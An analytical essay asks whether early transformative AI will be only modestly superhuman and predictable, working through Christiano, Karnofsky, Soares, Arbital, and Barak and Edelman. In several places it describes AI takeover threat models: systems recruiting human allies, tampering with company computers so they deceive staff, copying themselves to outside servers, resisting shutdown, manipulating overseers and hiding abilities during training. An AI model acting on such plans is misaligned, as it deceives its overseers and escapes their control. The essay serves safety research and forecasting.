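# Will early transformative AI be only modestly superhuman and largely predictable?

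## What early, transformative, modestly superhuman and predictable mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some AI safety researchers think the first such systems will be only modestly superhuman and largely predictable. They expect these systems to greatly speed up research or economic growth, but to be about as good as very able humans at planning, persuading and outmanoeuvring people. People would therefore be able to foresee most of what the systems plan.

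Predictability matters because it affects how people can prepare. If developers and governments can list the ways a system might escape supervision, gather resources or win over its overseers, they can block those routes and watch for warning signs. Otherwise, they need safeguards that hold whatever the system does, or they need to refrain from building it. Predictability, capability and danger are separate properties. A modern chess program plays far better than any human, and nobody can predict its moves, but it threatens no one. A system with ordinary human cunning that controls a power grid might be quite easy to predict and still do great damage.

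### Early transformative AI

In a 2016 Open Philanthropy post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He also gave three more concrete conditions, any of which would be enough. AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition, if it could do most of the world's existing jobs for roughly what it costs to employ people, or if an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition itself. Karnofsky stressed that a system could meet the definition while lacking many human abilities.

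A definition by effects is hard to apply. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that it is far from obvious what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The economists Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal set a numerical threshold, requiring total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) to grow at least three to five times as fast as its historical average (reported in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). But growth statistics lag behind technology, and laboratories might have built much stronger systems by the time the statistics showed the change. Early transformative AI here therefore means the first AI systems *able* to speed up research or economic growth on a historic scale, whether or not they have done so yet.

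None of these definitions includes skill in strategic domains, the activities that win or keep power over long periods: forecasting, persuasion, coalition building, and business, political or military planning. How much of that skill an early transformative system has depends a good deal on the definition used.

"Transformative" could be defined by how much a system speeds up AI research. Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* ranks AI systems by how useful they are to an AI company. A "3x AI" is as useful to the company as having its employees work three times faster. He guesses that such a system would feel about as smart as a weak junior engineer, though much faster and better read, and that a 10x AI would feel like a median engineer at a leading company. Total progress rises by less than labour because Greenblatt attributes only 40% of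 AI progress to software and the rest to other inputs, mainly computing hardware. He also reduces the gain from extra labour by a quarter because researchers need computing power for their experiments. Tripling labour therefore multiplies software progress by 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5 and total progress by 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 = 1.6. For a 10x AI, he estimates that total progress is multiplied by about 3.2. On these rough guesses, a system that doubles the pace of AI progress would feel about as smart as an engineer somewhere between the weak junior and the median, and would not be expected to outwit a government.

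Growth-based tests of whether AI is transformative also don't show whether it can do strategic work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year. Nearly all of the effect comes from automating existing tasks; faster discovery of new ideas adds well under one percent to labour productivity. AI could do half of all cognitive work while people still plan campaigns and mergers.

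Other definitions assume an answer to the question. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek say they asked contributors to a 2025 conference to assume what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called a "country of geniuses in a data center". They describe this as millions of systems, each at least a match for the most brilliant people alive in almost every kind of mental work and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Strategy is a kind of mental work, so this assumption implies that the systems at least match the best strategists. The productivity threshold that the three economists also propose does not imply this.

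In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) says that a system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on "some set" of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. This definition does not require superhuman strategy, because a system could qualify by beating the best people at research and hacking while planning no better than a competent army officer. His separate condition of "strategic awareness" requires only that a system be able to work out, about as well as humans can, what would follow if it gained computing power or stopped people from switching it off. A system with human-level understanding of strategy can therefore be among those whose pursuit of power Carlsmith thinks worth taking seriously.

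Which transformation comes first also matters. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, lists economic, scientific, epistemic and political candidates. One of the epistemic candidates is AI that makes strategic foresight more like weather forecasting. If that arrives first, the earliest transformative systems will, almost by definition, be superb at one of the strategic domains. But they might also help people predict other AI systems, so it is unclear whether this possibility supports or weakens the claim that early transformative AI will be only modestly superhuman and largely predictable.

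### Modestly superhuman

A modestly superhuman system is better than the best people at a task, but only by about as much as able people differ from one another. Its lead is closer to a world chess champion's over other grandmasters than to a grandmaster's over a child. Arbital's *Superintelligent*, an article in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes much the same distinction between systems that are weakly superhuman in a domain, which are better than all humans most of the time, and those that are strongly superhuman, which are better than all humans by a significant margin.

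An AI system's level of ability is always relative to a domain. *Keep the Future Human* argues that there is no single "human level" of intelligence, because people differ enormously in any given kind of mental work and an AI system may be far above them in one ability and well below them in another. Effort complicates the comparison further. *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored 87.5 percent on a set of puzzles where the average paid online worker gets about 64 percent. To do so, it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times and produced 5.7 billion tokens (fragments of words) of reasoning. Whether o3's result counts as superhuman depends on whether one measures its answers or the work it took to produce them.

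In this report, "capability gap" means the difference in skill, in a stated domain, between an AI system and the people trying to predict it. It excludes the system's advantages in speed, cost and number of copies. The gap also depends on who is doing the predicting. An AI system only as good as the best living political strategist would still be much better at political strategy than the engineers monitoring it.

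Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* gives a finer scale, with examples mostly from computer chess, and describes the surprises people should expect at each level.

| Level | Example | What people should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Chess programs of 1966 against a master | No surprising tactics |
| Infrahuman | Chess programs of 1986 against a master | Some surprising tactics, no surprise in overall performance |
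| Par-human | A home computer of 1991 against a strong amateur | People lose some contests |
| High-human | Chess programs just before 1996 | The program will probably see any strategy that people see |
| Superhuman | Chess programs of 2006 | The program always wins, partly by means that people did not consider |
| Efficient | Chess programs of about 2016 | Human advice no longer improves its play |
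| Strongly superhuman | Go programs of 2017 | People do not understand how it wins |

The claim about early transformative AI concerns the middle of this scale, from par-human to the lower edge of superhuman. Even a program weaker than its operators can play a move they did not expect, so "largely predictable" cannot mean free of surprises. People may also misjudge how far they are from the best possible performance. Arbital reports that Go players who had thought they were one or two handicap stones short of perfect play raised their estimate to three or four after facing the program AlphaGo.

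### Predicting a better player

According to an old argument, nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in their 1997 match. A programmer who could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. None of its programmers could play that well, so none of them could have predicted all its moves by thinking about the positions. They could have found the moves by running a second copy of the program, but then they would have been relying on the program instead of their own predictions.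 They did know that Deep Blue would try to win, and had good reason to expect that it usually would.

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a smarter agent will take while being fairly sure what those actions will achieve. This can seem paradoxical, since the moves in a game determine its result. Arbital resolves the paradox with an imaginary second player.

Suppose a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move before each of Deep Blue's turns. These forecasts can be perfectly calibrated even if the spectator is bad at predicting moves. With 20 legal moves, the spectator can give each one 5 percent, and one in twenty of the moves rated at 5 percent will occur. Now suppose another player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using the spectator's probabilities. In any given position, the spectator's forecast is the same for both players, yet the spectator should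 expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If every move gets 5 percent, RandomBlue is equally likely to play any legal move. A more expert spectator's probabilities would make RandomBlue play better, but it would still play each inferior move with the probability the spectator gave it, and a long game has many turns on which it could make a mistake.

The spectator's belief that Deep Blue chooses *well* is therefore not contained in the list of move probabilities. There would be no puzzle for someone with unlimited computing power, who could follow every line of play to its end. A human can't do this, so they have to hold the belief about the result separately.

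The spectator should also react to a surprising move in opposite ways depending on which player made it. Deep Blue plays a move z because it estimates that the expected value EU(z) is higher than EU(y) for every other legal move y. If the spectator had thought z unlikely, they should infer that z is stronger than it looked and that Deep Blue's prospects are better than they had believed. If RandomBlue plays the same z, the move was picked by chance and deserved its low odds, so the spectator can expect to win sooner.

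Arbital makes an exception for very simple, closed domains, where people may already know the best play, in which case no system can surprise them by playing better. Noughts and crosses is such a domain, chess is not, and it is much less clear whether politics and war are. One of the two main arguments for predictability assumes that extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy.

### Four things one might predict

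Predicting what an AI system will do can mean predicting its exact action, its kind of plan, its goal or the outcome. For Deep Blue, that might mean predicting a particular knight move, an attack on the king's side, the goal of winning, or the win itself. For an AI system working inside a company, it might mean predicting a particular line of code, an attempt by the system to copy itself to outside servers, the purpose of the copies, or whether the attempt succeeds.

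Predictability should not require foreseeing a system's exact actions. Able people cannot foresee one another's precise moves, and Vinge's argument rules it out for any system that is reliably better than its observers. The outcome is often the easiest of the four to predict and the least useful to a defender, because someone who knows only that Deep Blue will win does not know which square to guard.

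Knowing a system's goal would help to predict its behaviour, and observers can sometimes infer the goal from what the system's past actions have had in common. But knowing the goal is not always enough. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal completely and still could not anticipate its play. Some predictions are also possible without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine, who might recognise superconducting cables as an efficient way to carry electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, one may expect an AI system to seek computing power or to avoid being shut down, because those things serve many goals.

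The claim requires plans to be foreseeable in kind, which means that people anticipated a plan's general type, even if they did not anticipate its details. The prediction must be specific enough to help people choose a countermeasure. "It will acquire resources" is too general because it covers nearly every plan. "It will use its access to the build server to slip code into the next release" is specific enough for a security team to know where to look. The list of anticipated types must also be reasonably complete, since foreseeing nine kinds of plan helps a defender little if the system picks a tenth.

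Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses "cognitive uncontainability" to describe an AI system's ability to do things, within some domain, that people did not think of. In the strong form, people do not know all the rules of the domain and might fail to recognise the system's solution even if someone showed it to them in advance, like an eleventh-century reader looking at the blueprint of an air conditioner. This is worse than an ordinary omission, where defenders have overlooked an option that they could find by searching harder or consulting more people. Calling early transformative AI predictable means that its plans will involve little or no strong uncontainability and that ordinary omissions will be few. The article gives reason to doubt this, since it holds that superhuman performance in any rich domain strongly implies uncontainability, and it counts human psychology as a rich domain.

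### The argument in four premises

The case for the claim can now be put as a chain:

1. AI can transform research or the economy without superhuman skill in strategic domains.
2. The first AI systems that can do so will therefore be near human level in those domains.
3. When the capability gap in strategic domains is small, people can foresee a system's plans in kind.
4. The near-human period (the time between AI matching skilled people across most intellectual work and AI far surpassing them) lasts long enough, and people observe such systems often enough, for that foresight to be useful.

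Each of these premises can be false even if the others are true. Christiano (2022), in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, supports premise 1 by arguing that high speed and low cost will make AI transformative well before it has superhuman understanding of much of the world. The premise would be false if good research required the same kind of judgement as good strategy. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* raises this issue in discussing whether other strengths could substitute for good taste in choosing research directions.

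Premise 2 follows less directly from premise 1 than the word "therefore" implies. Even if a transformation does not *need* superhuman strategists, developers may end up with them anyway, as a by-product of training for other things or because businesses and armies will pay for them. Karnofsky himself thought that AI able to do most human jobs would probably far surpass people in some domains, but he did not say which.

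Premise 3 might be false even if the systems are near human level, because a small advantage repeated over many decisions could be enough to win by unexpected means. Premise 4 concerns time and experience. One commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* doubts that it would be easy to stop at a system that does autonomous research but is not yet significantly more competent than humans. If stopping there is hard, people might predict the early systems accurately but have only a few months to learn from them.

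Since the conclusion needs all four premises, modest doubts about each add up. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 percent sure that all four are true (0.8⁴). Different failures also need different responses. If the near-human period is short, people can still do much of the work before the systems exist, by listing the likely kinds of plan and building defences. But if even a small gap in ability makes an AI's plans unpredictable, spending more time on the list will not make it reliable.

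## The case that AI transforms research before it surpasses people at strategy

One argument for predictability is that AI could transform research while it is still near human level in strategic domains. People would then live with transformative AI before they face a system that can out-plan them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his reply to a list of reasons for pessimism by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Christiano warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument. The relevant ones are spread across the post, and they make a stronger case together.

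### Christiano's argument

Christiano thinks an AI system can be enormously useful without understanding the world better than people do. He finds it very unclear whether advanced AI will be alien and grasp many things that people do not, as Yudkowsky expects. A system might understand roughly what people understand, only slightly better, or it might understand less and compensate by carrying out one chain of thought much faster than a person could. He considers speed and low cost such large advantages that AI would probably transform the world "well before" it needed superhuman understanding of much of it. For example, a drug company would not need genius chemists if it could hire a hundred thousand adequate ones for the price of a hundred.

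He then describes how such systems would carry out impressive projects. Developers would train them on small tasks where mistakes show up quickly. Large projects would combine many of these tasks, with many people involved at first and fewer as automation spreads. No single system would need the whole plan, and the people dividing up the work would know what each part was for. Christiano also thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of research and development, so overseers could judge proposals they would never have thought of. This is less reassuring for strategy than for engineering, because a bad alliance may look sound for years and can't be tested the way engineers test a bridge design against load calculations.

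An AI system that was good at research might also be good at manipulating its overseers. Yudkowsky seems to expect this of any system powerful enough to end the danger from other AI. Christiano replies that if AI had the same relative strengths as people, superhuman research and superhuman persuasion would arrive at around the same time, and either could come first. He expects research to come first because developers who want research will train mainly for it, build tools for it and set many systems to work on it together, whereas a system trying to mislead a human judge would often be working alone. He also believes, "very weakly", that AI's comparative advantage is probably in research anyway, because research is so unlike anything humans evolved to do.

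Most of these reasons depend on what developers choose to train. They apply much more to systems built for research than to systems that businesses or armies train for persuasion or planning.

Christiano also expects less impressive systems to come before more impressive ones. Developers keep training AI to do impressive things, so training works against any system that hides its abilities. By the time a system can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen systems do something slightly less remarkable. He also expects AI to get better at improving AI gradually, without a sudden threshold. But this reasoning applies only to abilities that training exercises. Developers can test a system's programming thousands of times a day, but they can hardly test its ability to plan a ten-year political campaign, so it could be much better at strategy than its record shows.

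The near-human period could still be short. Christiano concedes that AI systems will end up "wildly superhuman", that there is probably no strong technological hurdle around human level, and that the trend of progress leaves little time between weak systems and very strong ones. He thinks AI could go from having a large impact on the world to making it unrecognisable within years, with a real chance that it takes only months. He also sees a good chance that powerful AI will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup.

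He has retracted part of the argument. He originally wrote that AI would transform the world "and obsolete human contributions to alignment" well before it needed superhuman understanding, but he later struck out the quoted words. The remaining claim allows that near-human AI could transform most research while people still have to do some of the work of making AI safe. This matters for any plan that relies on near-human systems to take over that work.

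### Transformation by quantity alone

Cheap labour could greatly speed up research even if its quality did not improve. Suppose that research output grows as labour raised to some power α, which is below 1 because additional researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for the same equipment. If α is 0.3, multiplying labour by 10,000 multiplies output by 10,000^0.3 = 10^1.2, or about 16. The field would then make about sixteen years of progress, at its old pace, in a single year.

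An increase of that size is conceivable. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei expects that the computing resources used to train a powerful model could also run millions of fast copies of it. A million copies at ten times human speed, the low end of his range, would do the work of ten million people, which is 10,000 times the labour of a field with a thousand researchers.

The exponent is much less certain. The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, and published estimates of this kind have weak foundations. One reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a Forethought paper on how fast AI could improve AI software, objected that it gave no justification for its estimate of the diminishing returns to parallel labour. The result changes a great deal with the exponent:

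| Exponent | Output from 10,000 times the labour | Labour needed for 10 times the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 times | 10 billion times |
| 0.2 | 6 times | 100,000 times |
| 0.3 | 16 times | 2,200 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 630 times | 27 times |

If the exponent is 0.1, adding more researchers would do little, and a transformation would require better ones. If it is 0.5, even a fairly small share of Amodei's millions of copies would be enough for a transformation.

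Greenblatt's guess that tripling labour multiplies software progress by 2.5 implies a higher exponent, about 0.83. But he was describing employees who work faster, which helps progress more than adding employees does. A fast researcher can use each result to choose the next step, while researchers working in parallel often have to start before they know what the others have found.

Suppose the 10,000-fold increase consists of 1,000 times as many researchers, each working ten times as fast. If output is proportional to speed and to the 0.3 power of the number of researchers, it grows by a factor of 10 × 1,000^0.3, or about 79. That estimate is generous, because cell cultures and clinical trials do not run faster when the scientists think faster. Amodei similarly notes that the physical world or other software may hold the systems back.

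This calculation supports the premise that AI can transform research without superhuman skill in strategy or anything else. But it assumes that more work of ordinary quality always helps. If a field needs an idea that no human-level mind would have, adding more researchers at that level will not produce it. The calculation also holds the quality of the AI's work fixed, which developers have no reason to do.

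### Human-level systems in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky has written about a very similar kind of AI, which he calls "human-level-ish." These systems can do roughly the intellectual work of a capable person, though their strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. He thinks making them safe could plausibly turn out to be easy or extremely hard.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a company develops an AI that has no body but can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age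 population.

There would be fewer copies if such AI came sooner. A commenter on *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* points out that short timelines leave less time to build computing hardware, and so expects millions of copies, or tens of millions at best. The difference matters little for research, because with an exponent of 0.3, a hundred times fewer copies would still produce about a quarter of the output.

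The number of AI systems could also grow quickly. Karnofsky expects them to earn money to buy more hardware, and to find ways of running more copies on the hardware they have. If most of the improvement came from adding copies, research could accelerate enormously while each system remained about as clever as a person. The same research could instead make each system more capable, which would soon end the near-human period.

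Karnofsky described these systems to show that they could be catastrophic. He supposes that, for some reason, AI systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, and argues that they could succeed without being cleverer than people. They might recruit human allies with money, promises or threats, and have them rent servers and buy property. They might exploit security holes in a company's computers so that the computers appeared to staff to be doing profitable work while doing something else. If armies had already given them control of drones, they might defend territory openly. Once they had a base that people could not easily shut down, they could build weapons and infiltrate other computers until they were strong enough to win.

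These kinds of plans are foreseeable. Karnofsky listed them years in advance by asking what a large, hostile and capable human population would do if it could act only through the internet. The list helps defenders, who could monitor server rentals, check for tampered logs and keep AI systems away from weapons. But foreseeing the plans may not be enough to stop them, and Karnofsky still thinks they might work. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning together.

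Even if Christiano's argument is right, people only have a better chance of knowing what to defend against. Whether they can defend themselves depends on how many AI systems there are, what those systems control and whether their goals include causing harm.

### One slightly abler successor at a time

Even if the first transformative systems are near human level, people will eventually have to deal with much more capable ones. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes building up to them in small steps. People would need to understand and oversee only the first trustworthy systems. Each generation would then build a slightly more capable successor that could also be trusted, so none would have to oversee a system far more capable than itself.

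In the essay's example, developers first train AI agents on machine learning projects that would take a human expert 12 months, and check that the agents follow instructions. They then ask the agents to build a system that can be trusted with 24-month projects. This works only if building that system would take a human expert 12 months or less. The new system then builds one that is reliable in other fields, such as diplomacy and leadership, and the process continues.

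The essay suggests running many 12-month agents together to assess one 24-month agent, even if a single 12-month agent could not judge its work. Another suggestion is to give the overseers answers that the trainee lacks. For instance, the overseers could collect forecasting questions about past events whose outcomes they know, then score the trainee's forecasts accurately even if they could not have made those forecasts themselves.

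If this worked, each system would stay close in capability to its overseer, even if both became far more capable than people. But the later systems would be predictable to other AI systems rather than directly to people, who would have to rely on a chain of reports from each generation about the next.

One commenter on the essay notes that small risks accumulate along the chain. If trustworthiness has a 98 percent chance of surviving each step, it has an 82 percent chance of surviving ten steps and a 36 percent chance of surviving fifty. The number of steps might be modest, since ten doublings would take the agents from one-year projects to projects of about a thousand years. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, whereas the essay's hope is that it will fall as partly reliable systems make more reliable ones. But the commenter expects each level of capability to bring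 new kinds of problems. For example, a method that stops one system from inventing facts may do nothing to stop the next from flattering its users.

The commenter also objects that the chain needs a trustworthy first system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a merely human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that an AI clever enough to solve it would be too dangerous to trust until someone had solved it. The essay answers that the first system needs only to follow instructions on year-long research projects like those developers trained it on, perhaps with thousands of copies working together. It does not have to exceed humanity's geniuses. Christiano's retraction is a reason for caution, because he withdrew what he had said about AI making human alignment work obsolete before it had superhuman understanding.

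The essay also accepts that thousands of these agents would collectively be smarter than the smartest geniuses. It treats this as harmless if each agent is trustworthy, since a thousand copies of an honest researcher would not suddenly want to take over. But it complicates predictability, because a team that can do better research than any individual might also plan better than any individual, even though its members are all near human level.

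### Whether good research needs general planning

Soares, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, holds a version of the objection that good research requires the same skills as good strategy. Karnofsky summarised his exchange with Soares in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) and put Soares's confidence at about 85 percent.

They considered an AI system that developers train to imitate a fictional alignment researcher, Alice. At first, the system can predict what she will do from superficial patterns, such as moving on to another artificial neuron when she finishes examining one. But eventually she has examined them all and must decide what to do next, which neither the earlier examples nor her instructions cover. Soares thinks that a system with only superficial patterns would wander, perhaps by examining the first neuron again. A system that kept making progress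 would have had to learn more general habits: asking what the work is ultimately for, keeping options open, gathering useful resources and removing obstacles. Those habits help with almost any goal, including taking power.

Ordinary research gives this some support. A researcher commenting on the discussion describes spending several weeks trying to prove a mathematical claim, concluding it was false, and then returning to why they had wanted the proof to look for another route. The researcher finds the same kind of replanning in work that lasts hours or minutes. A commenter on *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* similarly expects that any agent able to do a year of valuable research would probably be a general reasoner, able to ask why it was doing the research at all.

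Karnofsky replies that the necessary abilities could be narrower. He can imagine a system that does excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective. One commenter on the discussion supports this by arguing that research requires replanning, but the slow part is finding a useful and correct partial model among an enormous number of possibilities. If so, a system could gain most of its advantage from searching well and have only ordinary skill at replanning. A commenter on *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe* argues that a chess program can be extremely good at winning on the board without trying to prevent anyone from switching it off, and a system might pursue good research results in the same contained way.

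The best answer to Soares's argument combines these points with Christiano's picture of divided labour. Research does require planning, but in the quantity calculation every researcher plans only as well as a person. People and other systems can also do part of the planning by deciding which questions to pursue and when to abandon them. Skill at planning experiments need not bring equal skill at planning against opponents, because a rival politician, unlike a chemical reaction, will adapt to thwart a plan. Soares's argument is a good reason to doubt that research systems will be strategically naive, but it does not show that they must be strategically superhuman.

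Soares also thinks that research capable of changing a field ends up far from where it began, and that the researcher has to invent new concepts to get there. This part of his view is harder to answer, because sixteen years of progress in one year would produce much unfamiliar knowledge, even if each contributor thought no better than a person. People who had predicted the systems' plans at the start of the year might not recognise the options available by the end.

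Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained much as they were in 2023 did alignment research as good as some respectable published work while remaining plainly foolish in other ways. He said he would move towards Soares's view if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment.

Training has since moved away from the conditions of that test. Karnofsky had assumed that AI would be trained to imitate human text and then given a small amount of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. A later reviewer of the discussion cited the success of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models as evidence that reinforcement learning was more important than it had seemed. Both men agreed that pushing AI to achieve ambitious results and rewarding it mainly for outcomes would encourage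 the general power-seeking habits that worried Soares. The test might not settle their dispute anyway, because Soares rates much existing alignment research far lower than Karnofsky does. Karnofsky acknowledged that if they disagreed about whether the AI's papers were impressive, each would think he had been proved right.

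## The case that extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy

Christiano argues that AI becomes useful for research before it becomes much better than people at strategy. A second argument for predictability is that if the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead, a much more intelligent planner would gain little over an ordinary good one. This would hold for every later system as well as for the first. People would not have to hurry to learn from the near-human period, because AI would stay near human level at long-range planning. It would also matter less if Soares were right that good researchers must be good planners.

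The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this argument in a 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, and consider it more likely true than false. They are responding to the fear that AI systems with their own goals will defeat humanity. They say this would require both that powerful AI with long-term goals exists and that, in several key domains, *only* AI with long-term goals is powerful. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument and dispute the second.

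A long-term goal, in their sense, takes planning on the scale of conquering the world, which might include founding many companies, winning political campaigns in several countries or building laboratories in secret. A short-term goal ends in a result that people can judge on its merits, such as a won chess game, a bridge design or a piece of software. By contrast, nobody can be confident about a company's ten-year strategy until the company has carried it out.

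One reader of the essay objected that scientists also pursue very long programmes, while many chief executives think mainly about the next quarter. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, when it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. This is a fair criticism of how Barak and Edelman sort occupations, but their main claim is about the time horizon of a decision, whoever makes it.

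### Forecasts and how far they reach

Any plan depends on predicting the effects of one's actions. Barak and Edelman argue that prediction error grows with the horizon until it levels off at the error of some simple rule, such as "next year will be like an average year". Up to that point a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple one, often by a lot, but beyond it the two do equally well. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to concentrate on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but still possible to answer.

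Weather forecasting is their main example. Large computer simulations are most useful over days to weeks. Further out, a forecaster can do little better than quote the usual weather for the season. They think the same is largely true of forecasts for whole economies.

Chaos explains why extra skill buys so little at long range. In a chaotic system, small errors about the present grow exponentially. Heninger (2023) calculated the effect for pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round disks on the table. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown as large as a disk, since 5¹² is about 240 million. If the initial error is ε and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches D, the forecaster can follow the ball for

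n = log(D/ε) / log 5

bounces. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely adds log 1,000 / log 5 bounces, which is only about four.

Barak and Edelman argue that societies are sensitive to small differences and contain many people who are hard to predict, though they do not claim that societies are chaotic in the strict mathematical sense. AI Impacts, a research group, uses chaos to dismiss a kind of story in which an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events, too subtle for people to follow, that ends in human extinction. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could make the necessary predictions, because at some point the plan would depend on something chaotic.

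That seems right, but it leaves open how far ahead skilled forecasting works in politics, business or war, because the days-to-weeks figure applies to the atmosphere. If an excellent forecaster can outdo a good one over the course of an election campaign or a military operation, then extra intelligence helps with much of what people ordinarily call strategy. The argument is strongest for plans that take decades, and an AI system may not need such plans.

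### An AI chief executive against a human one

Barak and Edelman compare a firm whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers with a firm made up entirely of AI systems. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. They think this is also the relevant comparison for humanity, since people facing a hostile AI would have powerful AI tools of their own.

The AI advisers in the first firm have to explain their recommendations. One might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive can judge that reasoning and later check the result. An AI chief executive would be worth having only if it could find strategies that have no short explanation. Barak and Edelman compare such a strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may be justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies. The firm would have to follow the strategy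 blindly, perhaps for years. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that strategies of this kind work outside games, because real competitors and customers keep doing things that are not in the tree.

They expect AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking, marketing, visual design and at least parts of scientific discovery over the next few decades. For the sake of argument, they also assume a single system far better than everyone alive today in many fields. In their view, such a system could make long-term plans, but planning would not be its greatest advantage. They cannot rule out an AI executive with superhuman gut feelings it cannot explain, though they saw no sign of one in the deep learning of 2022.

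Chess is an awkward precedent for the human-led firm. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the program AlphaZero, presumably because the human partner would no longer contribute anything. They would reply that business is much less predictable than chess. Still, chess suggests that a human leader's contribution can disappear without much warning. One commenter on the essay asked how easily a person with AI advisers could become a figurehead for the AI. Another thought the human-led side would keep a different kind of advantage, because others would trust it more.

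The essay also gives a reason to expect weak AI strategists even if there is no ceiling. Suppose a system trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded only at the end of a long task. If each step has a 1 percent chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps, so the system has almost nothing to learn from. Developers may find ways around this. Reinforcement learning is already far more useful than it was in 2022, when Barak and Edelman called its success outside games very limited. One commenter also pointed out that language models learn a good deal about how the world changes over long periods even though they are trained to predict the next word.

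### The Swedish enlistment scores

To show that leadership rewards intelligence less than technical work does, Barak and Edelman use data from Sweden, where almost all young men once took a military enlistment test. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the results for men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later careers. The test covers problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability, and most men took it at 18. Scores run from 1 to 9, with the middle fifth of men receiving a 5 and the top 4 percent a 9. Barak and Edelman reproduce these averages:

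| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

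Chief executives of large companies make the longest-range decisions and earn the most, but they score lower on intelligence tests than doctors and economists. They average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly the 80th percentile. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean.

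But by that test, intelligence is not the key to medicine either. Doctors average only about 1.2 standard deviations above the middle, yet Barak and Edelman count medicine among the jobs that reward cognitive skill. The average scores of doctors and heads of large companies differ by 0.7 points, around a third of a standard deviation. Among chief executives, the average score also rises with company size.

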